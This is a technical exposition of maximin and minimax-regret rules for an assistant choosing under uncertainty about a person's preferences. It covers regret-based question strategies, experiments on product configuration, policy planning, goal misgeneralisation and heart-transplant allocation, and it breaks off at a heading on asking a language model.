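The lease wins under maximin because U contains weights near 0 and 1. If the person accepted only weights from 0.3 to 0.45, the worst values would be 3.6 for the flat near work and 3.3 for the flat near family, so maximin would pick the flat near work. Adding one implausible function that puts all the weight on family would reverse that choice.

Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the chooser's beliefs become more determinate, whereas maximin usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. Someone who saw only the assistant's choice could not tell whether it was based on a long interview or on no information. The guaranteed value is more informative because it never falls when U shrinks, and here it rises from 3 to 3.6.

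Researchers on preference-robust optimisation recognise the problem. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) aims to learn utilities more efficiently and make the optimisation less conservative. An agent can also trim the set statistically, as the hospital study does with its percentile ranges, but this can exclude the person's true weights. If each of five independent weights has a 90% chance of lying within its range, the chance that all five do is only 59%. The agent's guarantee covers the person only when all five weights lie within their ranges.

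### Where to put the zero

Maximin depends on the zero of each utility function, which is a practical problem for reward models because pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison but have different zeros, and the lowest score in an ensemble may come from the model with the lowest zero.

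Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring responses relative to those of their reference model, so a constant added to every score cancels out. However, the option maximin picks then depends on the reference. With the present lease as the reference, the flat near work is worth 9 under u1 and −3 under u2, the flat near family is worth −3 and 3, and the present lease is worth 0 under both, so maximin picks the present lease. With the flat near work as the reference, that flat is worth 0 under both functions and every other option is negative under u1, so maximin picks the flat near work.

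The reference always has a worst-case value of 0, and another option can exceed that only if it is better than the reference under every function in U. On a menu without lotteries, the rule therefore always selects an undominated reference. For example, if the flat near work is undominated, the rule will select it whenever the designer makes it the reference.

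## Minimax regret over the feasible utilities

Maximin selects the present lease (N) because the flat near work (A) might be worth 0, but it doesn't consider how much better another option might be. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best one available. If the person cares only about the commute, the lease falls 9 points short, because it is worth 3 and the flat near work is worth 12. If they care only about family, the flat near work falls 6 points short.

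### From pairwise regret to a choice

Boutilier and colleagues define the rule in three steps.

1. The pairwise regret of x against y is the most the person could lose by getting x instead of y: R(x, y) = max over u in U of (u(y) − u(x)).
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against anything on the menu S: MR(x) = max over y in S of R(x, y).
3. The minimax regret is the smallest value of MR(x) on the menu, and the rule picks an option that attains it.

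| Option chosen | Against A | Against B | Against N | Against D | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flat near work | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B: flat near family | 12 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| N: present lease | 9 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| D: dearer lease | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The rule picks A. The witness for A is u2 together with B, the best option under u2. The one negative entry shows that N dominates D, since D has lower utility than N under every function.

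We only need to check u1 and u2, because an option's regret is the largest of several straight-line functions of w and so peaks at one end of the range. If the person accepted only weights from 0.3 to 0.45, A would have a maximum regret of 0.6 (at w = 0.3) and B a maximum regret of 2.1 (at w = 0.45). The rule would still pick A, and the person could lose at most 0.6 points.

Minimax regret is as sensitive to the edges of U as maximin is. If that narrower range extended down to w = 0, A's maximum regret would rise to 6 while B's stayed at 2.1, so the rule would pick B.

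A lottery can reduce the maximum regret. If the assistant chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected regret is 12(1 − p) under u1 and 6p under u2. Both equal 4 at p = 2/3. No other mixture has a lower maximum, because with a weight of 1/3 on regret under u1 and 2/3 on regret under u2, A and B each average 4, N averages 5 and D averages 6. Every mixture therefore averages at least 4, and its maximum is at least its average.

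The maximin lottery has the opposite odds, 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. It is worth 4 under every function, but under u1 the person loses 8 compared with the flat near work. The regret lottery is worth 8 under u1 and only 2 under u2. As with maximin, the assistant has to commit to the result of the draw.

### Where the rule departs from maximin

Under minimax regret, a low utility counts against an option only if another option would have done better under the same utility function. Regan and Boutilier make this point about policies, and for that reason consider regret a more intuitive measure of performance.

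Suppose U also contained a function u3 for someone who dislikes the whole town. Under u3, B is worth −20, A −21, N −22 and D −23. Maximin would now pick B only because its worst value is one point higher than A's, under a function that makes every option bad. The regrets under u3 are only 0 to 3, so the maximum regrets in the table do not change and minimax regret still picks A.

The rule also avoids sacrificing a large gain under one utility for a small gain under another, as maximin did in the earlier example by keeping the lease when A was worth 1,200 under u1 and 2.9 under u2. A's maximum regret is 3.1, because B is worth 6 under u2. The lease's maximum regret is 1,197.

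The two rules agree if the best attainable utility is the same value c under every function. The regret of x under u is then c − u(x), and its maximum regret is c minus its lowest utility, so minimising the maximum regret also maximises the lowest utility. c only needs to be the same at the corners of U, because the highest regret and the lowest utility both occur there. If the utilities under u2 were twice as large, B would be worth 12 and N would be worth 6. The maximum regrets of A, B, N and D would be 12, 12, 9 and 10, which are 12 minus their worst values of 0, 0, 3 and 2, so both rules would keep the lease.

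That doubling changes none of the person's preferences, so the advantage of minimax regret over maximin depends on having a defensible common unit for the utility functions. If the functions have such a unit, minimax regret usually leads to more sensible choices when they differ in how much the person could gain.

#### Five product configurations

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the rule with a product that has three relevant yes-or-no features. Its utility is the sum of two parts. One depends on the first and second features together, the other on the second and third. The software knows only bounds on each part, and technical constraints leave five feasible configurations:

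| Features present | First part | Second part | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 to 17 | 2 to 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 to 17 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 to 11 | 2 to 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 only | 10 to 11 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 15 |

The last column gives the published figures. The bounds in the table imply that the final entry should be 11, but this correction does not affect the choice.

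Minimax regret picks the configuration with features 1 and 2. The configuration with all three features has the same first part, whose value cancels, so the chosen configuration can lose to it only on the second part, by at most 4 − 0 = 4. Against the configuration with features 1 and 3, the differences on the first and second parts can add up to a loss of (8 − 9) + (8 − 0) = 7. No other configuration can beat the chosen one by more than 7.

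Maximin would pick the configuration with features 2 and 3, which guarantees 12 points. But this could leave the customer 15 points worse off than choosing features 1 and 2, which might be worth 27 points when features 2 and 3 are worth 12.

### Computing the choice on a large menu

With a billion configurations, no program can fill in a table of pairwise regrets. Boutilier and colleagues restate the problem as choosing an option x and a number M so that M is as small as possible, subject to M ≥ R(x, y) for every rival y. This still leaves one constraint per rival, so they add the constraints gradually, by a method known as constraint generation:

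1. Start with a short list of rivals, such as one arbitrary option.
2. Find the option whose largest regret against the rivals on the list is smallest. This figure is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the list leaves out some rivals.
3. Compute this option's maximum regret against the whole menu, and note the rival that causes it. This figure is an upper bound, because the agent could stop and choose the option.
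4. If the two figures are equal, stop. Otherwise add that rival to the list and go back to step 2.

For the housing menu, suppose the list starts with B. The option with the least regret against B is B itself, so the lower bound is 0. B's true maximum regret is 12, against A, so A is added to the list. The program then picks A, and the lower bound rises to 6. A's true maximum regret is also 6, so the program stops without adding N or D as rivals.

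Steps 2 and 3 are integer programs, which are linear programs with some yes-or-no variables. They stay fairly small when utility is a sum of parts, because pairwise regret is then also a sum, as in the product example. If the person has compared whole configurations, the bounds on the parts are no longer independent, and Boutilier and colleagues add variables to keep the program for maximum regret linear.

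They tested the method on two realistic problems:

| Problem | Possible configurations | Constraints needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 61,917,360,000 | 63 | 15 seconds |
| House purchase | 47,775,744 | 7 | 0.48 seconds |

These numbers are small largely because of the structure of the utility functions. On randomly generated problems, the time grew exponentially with the number of features, although problems with 30 features still needed only 47 constraints on average. A program can also stop early and use the two bounds. In a car-rental run that needed 57 constraints and almost 25 seconds, the program generated the first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds, and the lower bound rose fastest at the start.

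### Policies with unknown rewards

Regan and Boutilier apply the rule to an agent that acts repeatedly and knows everything about its task except the rewards, so the unknown is what the person wants. If f and g are the expected discounted action counts of two policies (μ in the previous section), the regret of f under a reward function r is

max over g of (r·g − r·f).

The agent chooses f to minimise its largest regret over all feasible r. If that regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ in expected value, whichever feasible r describes the person's true rewards.

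The usual step-by-step method for robust planning doesn't work here because it would let the adversary choose the rewards separately at each stage, as if the person's preferences changed between stages. Constraint generation avoids this because each witness consists of a single reward function that applies at every stage and the best policy for it.

Choosing a policy against the current list of witnesses is an ordinary linear program. Finding the next witness takes far longer because it needs a binary variable for every combination of state and action. In 2009 this restricted the exact method to small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting those variables take fractional values. This removes the guarantee that the method converges, but the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

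#### The comparison with maximin

They compared minimax regret with maximin on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions about bounds on the rewards, and the program recomputed its policies after each answer. When the program also used minimax regret to choose its questions, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50. Under the true rewards, the minimax regret policies did much better than the maximin policies.

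Minimax regret even achieved better worst-case values than maximin, except in the early stages. This would be impossible for a fixed set of reward functions, since maximin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The advantage must therefore come from the questions asked under minimax regret, which narrowed the set more usefully.

A second test involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Maximum regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based method asked about only 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions.

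These results support using minimax regret in a system that can ask questions. They are weaker evidence for using it in an assistant that cannot reach the person, because some of the difference came from the quality of the questions. Maximin was also considerably faster to compute.

### The objection from irrelevant options

Suppose the assistant finds a fifth option, E, a house beside the family. It is worth −10 under u1, because the commute is terrible, and 14 under u2.

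| Option | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Maximum regret with E | Maximum regret without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| N | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| E | 22 | 0 | 22 | (not available) |

Minimax regret now picks N instead of A, even though A and N are exactly as good as before. A is still 9 points better than N under u1, and N is still 3 points better than A under u2. The rule does not pick E, because E has the largest maximum regret.

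Minimax regret therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option never make a rejected one acceptable. The other three rules satisfy this condition because, after E is added, a dominated option is still dominated, an option that was not best under a given utility function is still not best under it, and the worst value of each existing option is unchanged.

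The effect is easy to exploit. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option. In the housing example, raising E's value under u2 from 14 to 16 makes the rule pick B. A letting agent who knew that the assistant used minimax regret could steer the assistant to the flat near work, the present lease or the flat near family by advertising a house it would never choose.

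Lotteries do not solve the problem. Suppose E were worth −1,000 under u1 and 14 under u2. The best lottery would not include E, but its probability of selecting A would still fall from 2/3 to 2/9.

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which the unknown is another player's move. A player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Describing this behaviour requires a choice function, because no single ranking can describe it.

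### What the axioms allow

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse it, and Boutilier and colleagues add that he could not give a "categorical" defence of it. *Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, is an early axiomatic study of rules for choosing when the state of the world is unknown. The aim of such a study is to find which conditions a rule satisfies, and which combinations only one rule can satisfy.

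*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) shows that the standard axioms, when applied to a single ranking across all menus, lead to maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution. Axioms for minimax regret have to apply within each menu separately. Maximin can use a single ranking across menus, but it drops the independence axiom.

This exchange is clearest in an example. Suppose there is an even chance that the person will inherit a house, worth 0 under u1 and 24 under u2, and will live there whatever the assistant signs. Averaging each option with the house gives:

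| Option | u1 | u2 | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| N | 1.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 1 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

Maximin switches from N to A, although the assistant's decision makes no difference if the person inherits the house. Minimax regret still picks A. Under a given utility function, the house adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels out of the regrets, which are all half as large as before. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this kind of independence among its axioms for a version of minimax regret.

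The agent's choice can therefore depend on seemingly irrelevant things, namely an outcome the agent cannot influence under maximin and an option the agent does not take under minimax regret. An agent that maximises a single average utility function has neither problem.

Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) unifies several axiomatisations of the rule. One of its main ideas is to treat violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the agent doesn't reduce to a single probability distribution. This helps an observer interpret such violations, but does not show that they are reasonable.

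Axiomatic results also depend on which utilities are possible. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms still single out maximin when the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the agent can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms. The function u3, under which every option in town is terrible, is such a state if no possible home would have a higher utility under it than these options do. Puppe and Schlag find that the result for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

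#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a large class of irrelevant options does not affect how the rule ranks the others. An option's regret under a function depends on the rest of the menu only through the best utility available under that function. A new option therefore changes the others' regrets only if it is strictly better than all of them under some function in U. In the original housing example, it would have to be worth more than 12 under u1, more than 6 under u2, or more than the best existing option at some weight in between. If it were better only at weights in between, the existing options' maximum regrets would not change, since these occur at the ends of the range.

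*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when someone adds a clearly worse version of it. A landlord could not make the present lease more attractive to the assistant by advertising the same lease at a higher rent.

This narrows the objection but does not answer it. E is best if the person cares mostly about family, so with E available, they could lose more than the assistant thought. That matters for how much the assistant should worry about choosing before it can reach the person. It is less clear why it should affect the choice between A and N, since both forgo E and the difference between them under each utility function is the same as before.

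Boutilier and colleagues concede that the rule violates the condition. They reply that they use regret to measure the software's uncertainty about the customer, rather than to model how people feel about missed opportunities. They also argue that a few questions usually make the maximum regret very low. The second argument is a good answer to the complaint that minimax regret is too cautious, but it doesn't address menu dependence when the person cannot answer questions. Menu dependence matters less in their application, where technical constraints determine the menu and no outsider can add to it.

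An assistant could also fix its benchmark before searching. If it always measured losses from 12 under u1 and 6 under u2, adding E would not affect its choice between the original options. The designer would have to justify those two numbers, much as the designer of a pessimistic reward model has to justify a reference response.

### When the environment is unknown

Recent research on minimax regret often concerns agents that know what counts as success but do not know how the world will respond. Regret is defined the same way, with possible environments in place of utility functions, but the computation can be much harder.

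#### Preparing several policies

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos et al., 2026) considers a finite list of environments that may differ in both transitions and rewards. The agent must prepare its policies in advance and learns which environment it is in just before it acts. A rescue team, for example, may be able to train for only a few of the possible layouts of a disaster area.

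Finding the best set of k policies is NP-hard even when k is 1, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof encodes a Boolean satisfiability problem by turning each clause into an environment and having a policy assign true or false to each variable. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause.

The encoding varies the transitions, keeps the rewards fixed, and restricts the agent to policies that do not randomise, so it doesn't show that unknown preferences are equally hard to handle. If the transitions are known, the reward function is one of a finite list, and the agent may randomise, then the agent can compute the best value for each reward function and find the minimax regret policy with one linear program.

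Lutz and colleagues also give an exact search algorithm, which they tested on 13 problems with a single policy and a five-minute limit. It found the lowest regret of any method on 11 and proved its answer optimal on 9, compared with 3 for the best existing exact method. On a taxi problem, it reduced the maximum regret to 12.5, while no other method got below 21.3. The largest improvement consistently came from preparing a second policy, which eliminated regret on two of the benchmarks.

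The same idea applies to unknown utilities. If the assistant could reserve both flats until the person returned, the maximum regret would fall from 6 to 0, because at every w one of the two flats is the best option. Paying a deposit to hold both may therefore be worthwhile.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards fixed and treats only the transitions as unknown. The agent doesn't know the true environment and has to learn from experience which of its prepared policies to use. In one example, a machine has a slip level between 0 and 1 and nine possible calibrations. A single calibration at 1/2 has a maximum regret of 1/4. Preparing three calibrations, at 0, 1/2 and 1, reduces this to 1/16.

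An agent can efficiently compute a given policy's worst-case value under the common assumption that uncertainty about one action is independent of uncertainty about the others. Even under this assumption, it is hard to certify that the policy's maximum regret is below some limit, because the worst environment has to be bad for that policy and good for the policy it is compared with. These requirements conflict if both policies rely on the same uncertain transition.

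The largest loss may then occur in the interior of the set. In a small example with an unknown probability x, one policy beats another by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, so checking only the endpoints would miss the maximum. Checking the corners was enough in the housing example, where the unknown was the utility function.

Their experiments use an approximate method. In a simulated data centre, the estimated maximum regret was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because they come from 1,000 sampled environments, which might not include the worst one. They also assume that the agent always uses the best policy it has prepared. With ten policies, the agent identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, although the policy it recommended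 was usually almost as good.

#### Training against the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the rule to train agents. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In their main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that goes to that corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese.

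The maze is the unknown here. The training method has access to the true reward, and an adversary picks the mazes where the current policy's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results:

- Suppose training maximises average reward to within ε of the optimum, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If mazes that distinguish the two goals make up no more than a share ε of the training set, the resulting policy may still pursue the wrong goal after deployment.
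- If training instead gets within ε of the minimax expected regret, the policy is within ε of optimal for every possible mixture of the mazes.

The second result is so strong because the mouse can see the maze. An ideal policy goes to the cheese wherever it is and has zero regret in every maze. The housing assistant, however, cannot see w, and no single lease has a maximum regret below 6.

In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes taught the mouse to go to the corner unless around 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked when the proportion was 1%, and some worked at lower proportions. The most flexible adversary, given exact regret values, prevented the problem in all three test environments at every positive proportion tested, down to 0.001%.

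Exact regret is usually unavailable because computing it requires the best possible score in each maze. In a harder game with keys and chests, training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when that score had to be estimated from the agent's own best attempts. If the agent has never done well in a solvable maze, the estimated best score is too low, and so is the estimated regret.

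The paper shows that maximising the worst-case reward can also lead to goal misgeneralisation when some mazes have a low best possible score, so it would not be a safe substitute for minimax regret. The same problem arose in the housing example, where the maximin choice depended on u3 rather than on the rest of U.

None of this helps an agent discover what people want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare mazes the adversary seeks out, but acknowledge that designers may misspecify it there. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in those mazes, so the agent would face both an unknown reward and an unknown environment.

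## Using regret to decide what to ask

Once the assistant can reach the person, it can reduce regret by asking questions before it chooses. Boutilier and colleagues set this out as a loop:

1. Compute the minimax regret over the current feasible utility set U.
2. If it is below an acceptable level τ, stop and choose the minimax regret option.
3. Otherwise, ask the person a question.
4. Remove from U every utility function that conflicts with the answer, and go back to step 1.

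If the menu stays the same, removing functions from U cannot raise any option's maximum regret, so minimax regret never increases. A designer could set τ to zero, so that the agent stops only when it can prove an option is optimal, or to the level at which reducing regret further isn't worth the person's time.

An option with zero regret is best under every function left in U, whatever the units of those functions. An agent can therefore avoid the problem of choosing a common unit by asking until regret reaches zero, but not if it stops at a positive τ.

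### Comparing the current choice with its witness

In the housing example, the minimax regret starts at 6. The current choice is the flat near work (A), and its witness is u2 with the flat near family (B). The table gives the minimax regret after each answer to four possible questions.

| Question | If the person picks the first | If the person picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0 | 0 |
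| A or N? | 1.5 | 0 |
| B or N? | 3 | 0 |
| N or D? | 6 | (impossible under U) |

The best question is "A or B?", which compares the current choice with its witness. The answer shows whether w is above or below 1/3, so the flat the person picks is the best option and regret is zero.

Asking "B or N?" is less useful. If the person picks B, then w is below 1/2, but that doesn't tell the assistant which flat is better. B could be 3 points worse than A (at w = 1/2), and the present lease (N) could be 3 points worse than the best flat, so the minimax regret is 3.

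One question is not always enough. Suppose the menu also includes the flat halfway between work and family (M), which is worth 5 under both functions. The current choice is still A and its witness is still B, but asking "A or B?" now leaves a regret of 1 whichever flat the person picks, because M could be one point better than that flat. If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the assistant can stop there. If not, it can ask the person to compare M with the flat they picked, which brings regret to zero.

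The units affect which question the assistant asks first. If we triple u2, the current choice becomes N, and A and B are equally damaging witnesses, so the assistant would ask the person to compare N with one of them. If it asks "A or N?" and the person picks A, the regret is 3 and the assistant still has to ask "A or B?". It reaches the same decision but asks one unnecessary question.

### Bound questions and two ways to choose them

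A program can ask a bound question, such as whether one utility is above a given number, instead of asking for a comparison. One way to ask it is with a standard gamble. If utility is a sum of parts, the question can be about a single part, such as one pairing of product features, but the parts then need a common scale. Money can provide one. Otherwise, the program has to ask a few extra questions to calibrate the parts.

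Boutilier and colleagues propose several strategies for choosing bound questions. The simplest, called halve largest gap, finds the unknown utility with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether it lies above the midpoint, so that either answer halves the gap.

This strategy guarantees that regret is no greater than ε after about n log₂(m/ε) questions. Here n is the number of unknown utilities, and m is the sum of the widest gaps within each part, which is an upper limit on the minimax regret at the start. After n questions, every gap is at most half as wide as the widest one was, and after kn questions the limit has fallen to at most m/2ᵏ.

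In the example of five product configurations, the feasible products involve six unknown utilities. The widest gaps are 8 in the first part and 10 in the second, so m is 18. The guarantee for a regret of 1 is then 6 × log₂ 18, or about 25 questions.

Under the current-solution strategy, the program considers only the utilities that determine the value of the current choice or its witness, and asks about the one with the widest gap between its bounds. In the product example, the current choice has features 1 and 2, with a maximum regret of 7, and its witness has features 1 and 3. The second part of the current choice has the widest gap, from 0 to 10, so the program asks whether it is worth more than 5.

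- If the customer says yes, the minimax regret falls from 7 to 2.
- If the customer says no, the program switches to the configuration with all three features, which has a maximum regret of 5.

After a yes, the program asks whether the first part of the current choice is worth more than 13. A second yes brings regret to zero. Two questions are therefore enough to show that no other product can beat this one, even though its utility could still be anywhere from 18 to 27.

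The halve-largest-gap strategy would begin with the same question here. The two strategies differ more on large problems, where most of the unknown utilities do not affect the current choice.

### Experiments with simulated users

Boutilier and colleagues tested their strategies on simulated users. For each trial they drew a random utility function within the initial bounds, then used it to answer every bound question correctly. They averaged the results over 45 trials.

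| Problem | Regret at the start, as a share of the optimum | Regret under the current-solution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | Under 2% after 80 questions |
| House purchase | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions |

In the car rental experiment, regret was almost zero within 160 questions. The paper gives 150 unknown utilities for this experiment but 435 when it introduces the problem, so the user could have answered about one question per utility or far fewer. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase, but consider that number reasonable for high-stakes decisions.

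The halve-largest-gap strategy did much worse because it ignores which products exist and so wastes questions on combinations that nobody can buy. The current-solution strategy needed 83 seconds of computing per question in car rental, but limiting this to five seconds barely reduced the questions' effectiveness.

A strategy that needs even less computation, a tenth of a second per question, did almost as well. It considers only the product with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, and asks about whichever of their parts has the widest gap. On small problems, this strategy and the current-solution strategy reduced regret almost as fast as a method that calculated the effect of every possible question.

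These experiments didn't include comparison questions. Boutilier and colleagues expected the current-solution strategy to work well with such questions too, but they are less certain to reduce regret. If the person prefers the current choice to its witness, the utility function that made the current choice look bad is removed from U. If they prefer the witness, that function stays in U, and regret may not fall.

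Regan and Boutilier adapted both strategies to policies with unknown rewards. In their version of the current-solution strategy, the system multiplies the gap in each reward by how often the current policy or its witness would collect that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest product. On the random problems they also used to compare minimax regret with maximin, the policy was close to optimal well before regret reached zero, so the later questions mainly helped prove the policy's quality.

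By the end, the halve-largest-gap strategy had reduced the total width of the reward intervals to 15.6% of its original value. The current-solution strategy had reduced it only to 67.8%, yet it eliminated regret faster. With this strategy, the agent asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about some of the important ones. An agent can therefore know much less about what a person wants and still make a better choice, if it has asked about the important rewards.

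### Real people and heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues tested elicitation on real people in their heart-transplant study, but they did not use regret to choose the questions. Many earlier studies of organ allocation asked people which of two patients should get priority, which Zilberstein and colleagues think confuses means with ends. They instead asked participants to compare the results of two allocation policies, and used an optimisation program to find a policy that would achieve the results people wanted.

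Six figures described each set of results:

- the average number of life-years gained per donor heart
- survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the average distance that a heart travels

Participants could choose either set of results or answer "too close to call".

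The program models utility as a weighted sum of the six figures and searches for the weights in two phases. In the first phase, which lasts up to 30 questions, it finds a central point in the region of weights that are still possible. The person then compares two sets of results that would be equally good at that point, so the answer cuts through the middle of the region. If the weights are still not precise enough, the second phase starts with millions of candidates. The person sorts a small random sample of them through pairwise comparisons, and the program discards every candidate that the resulting order rules out. If all the answers are accurate, the final weights are within a chosen distance of the true ones, here 0.05.

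The 26 people who completed the interview answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded those who gave up, which happened after an average of 8.3 questions. An agent should therefore be ready for an interview to end early. Regret is useful because after every answer the agent has a recommended option and a limit on how much the person could lose by accepting it.

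Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. If we count a prediction as wrong only when it contradicts the answer by more than 0.1 in utility, accuracy rises to 91.2%. Most of the errors therefore involved results to which the model assigned nearly equal utilities.

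Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and asked them to predict each participant's final ten answers. The best configuration was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is only four answers out of 130, too few to show that the weighted sum is better, but the language models clearly offered no large improvement.

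On average, participants gave life-years a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28, and nothing else more than 0.12. They disagreed considerably. For example, the weight for hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The participants came from academic communities, so these averages may not represent patients or the public.

The optimised policy achieved 0.95 of the best result possible with hindsight, compared with 0.66 for the existing US policy. Most of that improvement was possible without the interviews. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years achieved 0.92 without using anyone's weights. The clearest benefit of using the weights was for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the optimised policy and 60.8% under the simple one.

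#### Learning the weights or finding one good option

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would remain useful when the available policies changed, so they did not rely on regret. A bound on regret for one set of policies does not generally hold for another.

The housing example shows why. Suppose the person prefers A to B, so w is above 1/3 and A has zero regret. The assistant then finds the house beside the family, worth −10 under u1 and 14 under u2. At w = 1/3, the house is worth 6 and A is worth 4, so A's maximum regret rises to 2 and the assistant has to ask another question. If it had already learned that w was close to 0.6, it would know that A is much better than the house.

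Regret can also serve to learn the weights if the menu is broad enough. Scale the true weights u and the estimated weights û to length 1, and let the menu contain every possible set of results of length 1. The best set of results under u is then u itself, with a utility of 1. If the agent chooses û instead, the regret is

1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²,

which is half the squared distance between the two sets of weights. To bring this distance down to 0.05, the agent must reduce the maximum regret to 0.00125.

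In simulations with six weights, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than a regret-based method adapted in this way. It also did better than either phase alone. But the simulations tested how quickly each method learns the weights, and regret-based questions were designed to avoid having to learn them. To help someone choose a single lease, the assistant should base its questions on regret over the available leases. Learning the weights makes more sense for a policy that officials will revise as donors, patients and medical practice change.

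### Mistaken answers

The loop treats every answer as correct and permanent. Boutilier and colleagues design their strategies so that either answer to a question leaves at least one function in U, which means a person can never give an inconsistent answer. This keeps the calculations simple, but the program cannot detect a mistake, and the reported regret falls whether or not the answer is right.

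The loss from a mistaken answer depends on how close the options are in value to the person. Suppose the person's weight is 0.3, but they answer "A" to "A or B?". The assistant rents A and reports a regret of zero, but the person loses 0.6 points. If they care only about family and answer wrongly, they lose 6 points.

One remedy is to interpret answers less strictly. Zilberstein and colleagues treat a preference for x over y as evidence only that x is worse than y by at most δ. If δ is 0.9, an answer of "A" means that 12w is at least 6(1 − w) − 0.9, so w is at least 0.283 and the true weight of 0.3 stays in U. The maximum regret is then 0.9 instead of zero, which is a more realistic limit.

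A margin helps with misjudgements between similar options, but not when someone presses the wrong button. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of inconsistent answers. If the limit is one, the assistant keeps any function that conflicts with at most one answer. A single answer of "A" then rules out nothing, but a second one establishes that w is above 1/3. This requires more questions, and repeating a question doesn't help if the person misunderstands it the same way both times.

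A program can also estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, consider people who say, with random errors, how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, their program re-ranks the options and usually asks the person to compare the leading option with the highest-ranked option they have not yet compared it with. This resembles the current-solution strategy. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that a direct comparison is the single question that most improves the estimate of the difference between two options. If the person has compared each of them only with a third option, the variance of the estimated difference is twice that of a single answer. Adding a direct comparison reduces it to two-thirds that of a single answer.

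The program stops asking questions when the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best option is at most 10%. In simulations with a cap on the number of questions, this rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional comparisons that the cap allowed. Among the runs that the rule ended, the loss exceeded 5% at most 9.5% of the time, which is within the 10% limit. However, the probabilities depend on assumptions about the size of people's errors, and the users were again simulated.

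People may also give false answers on purpose. Someone choosing their own home has little reason to, but a member of a group might. In the heart-transplant study, a participant whose true weight for life-years was 0.37 could have raised the average of the 26 participants by about 0.024 by answering as though it were 1. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that other ways of combining the weights could discourage this.

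### Asking a language model instead

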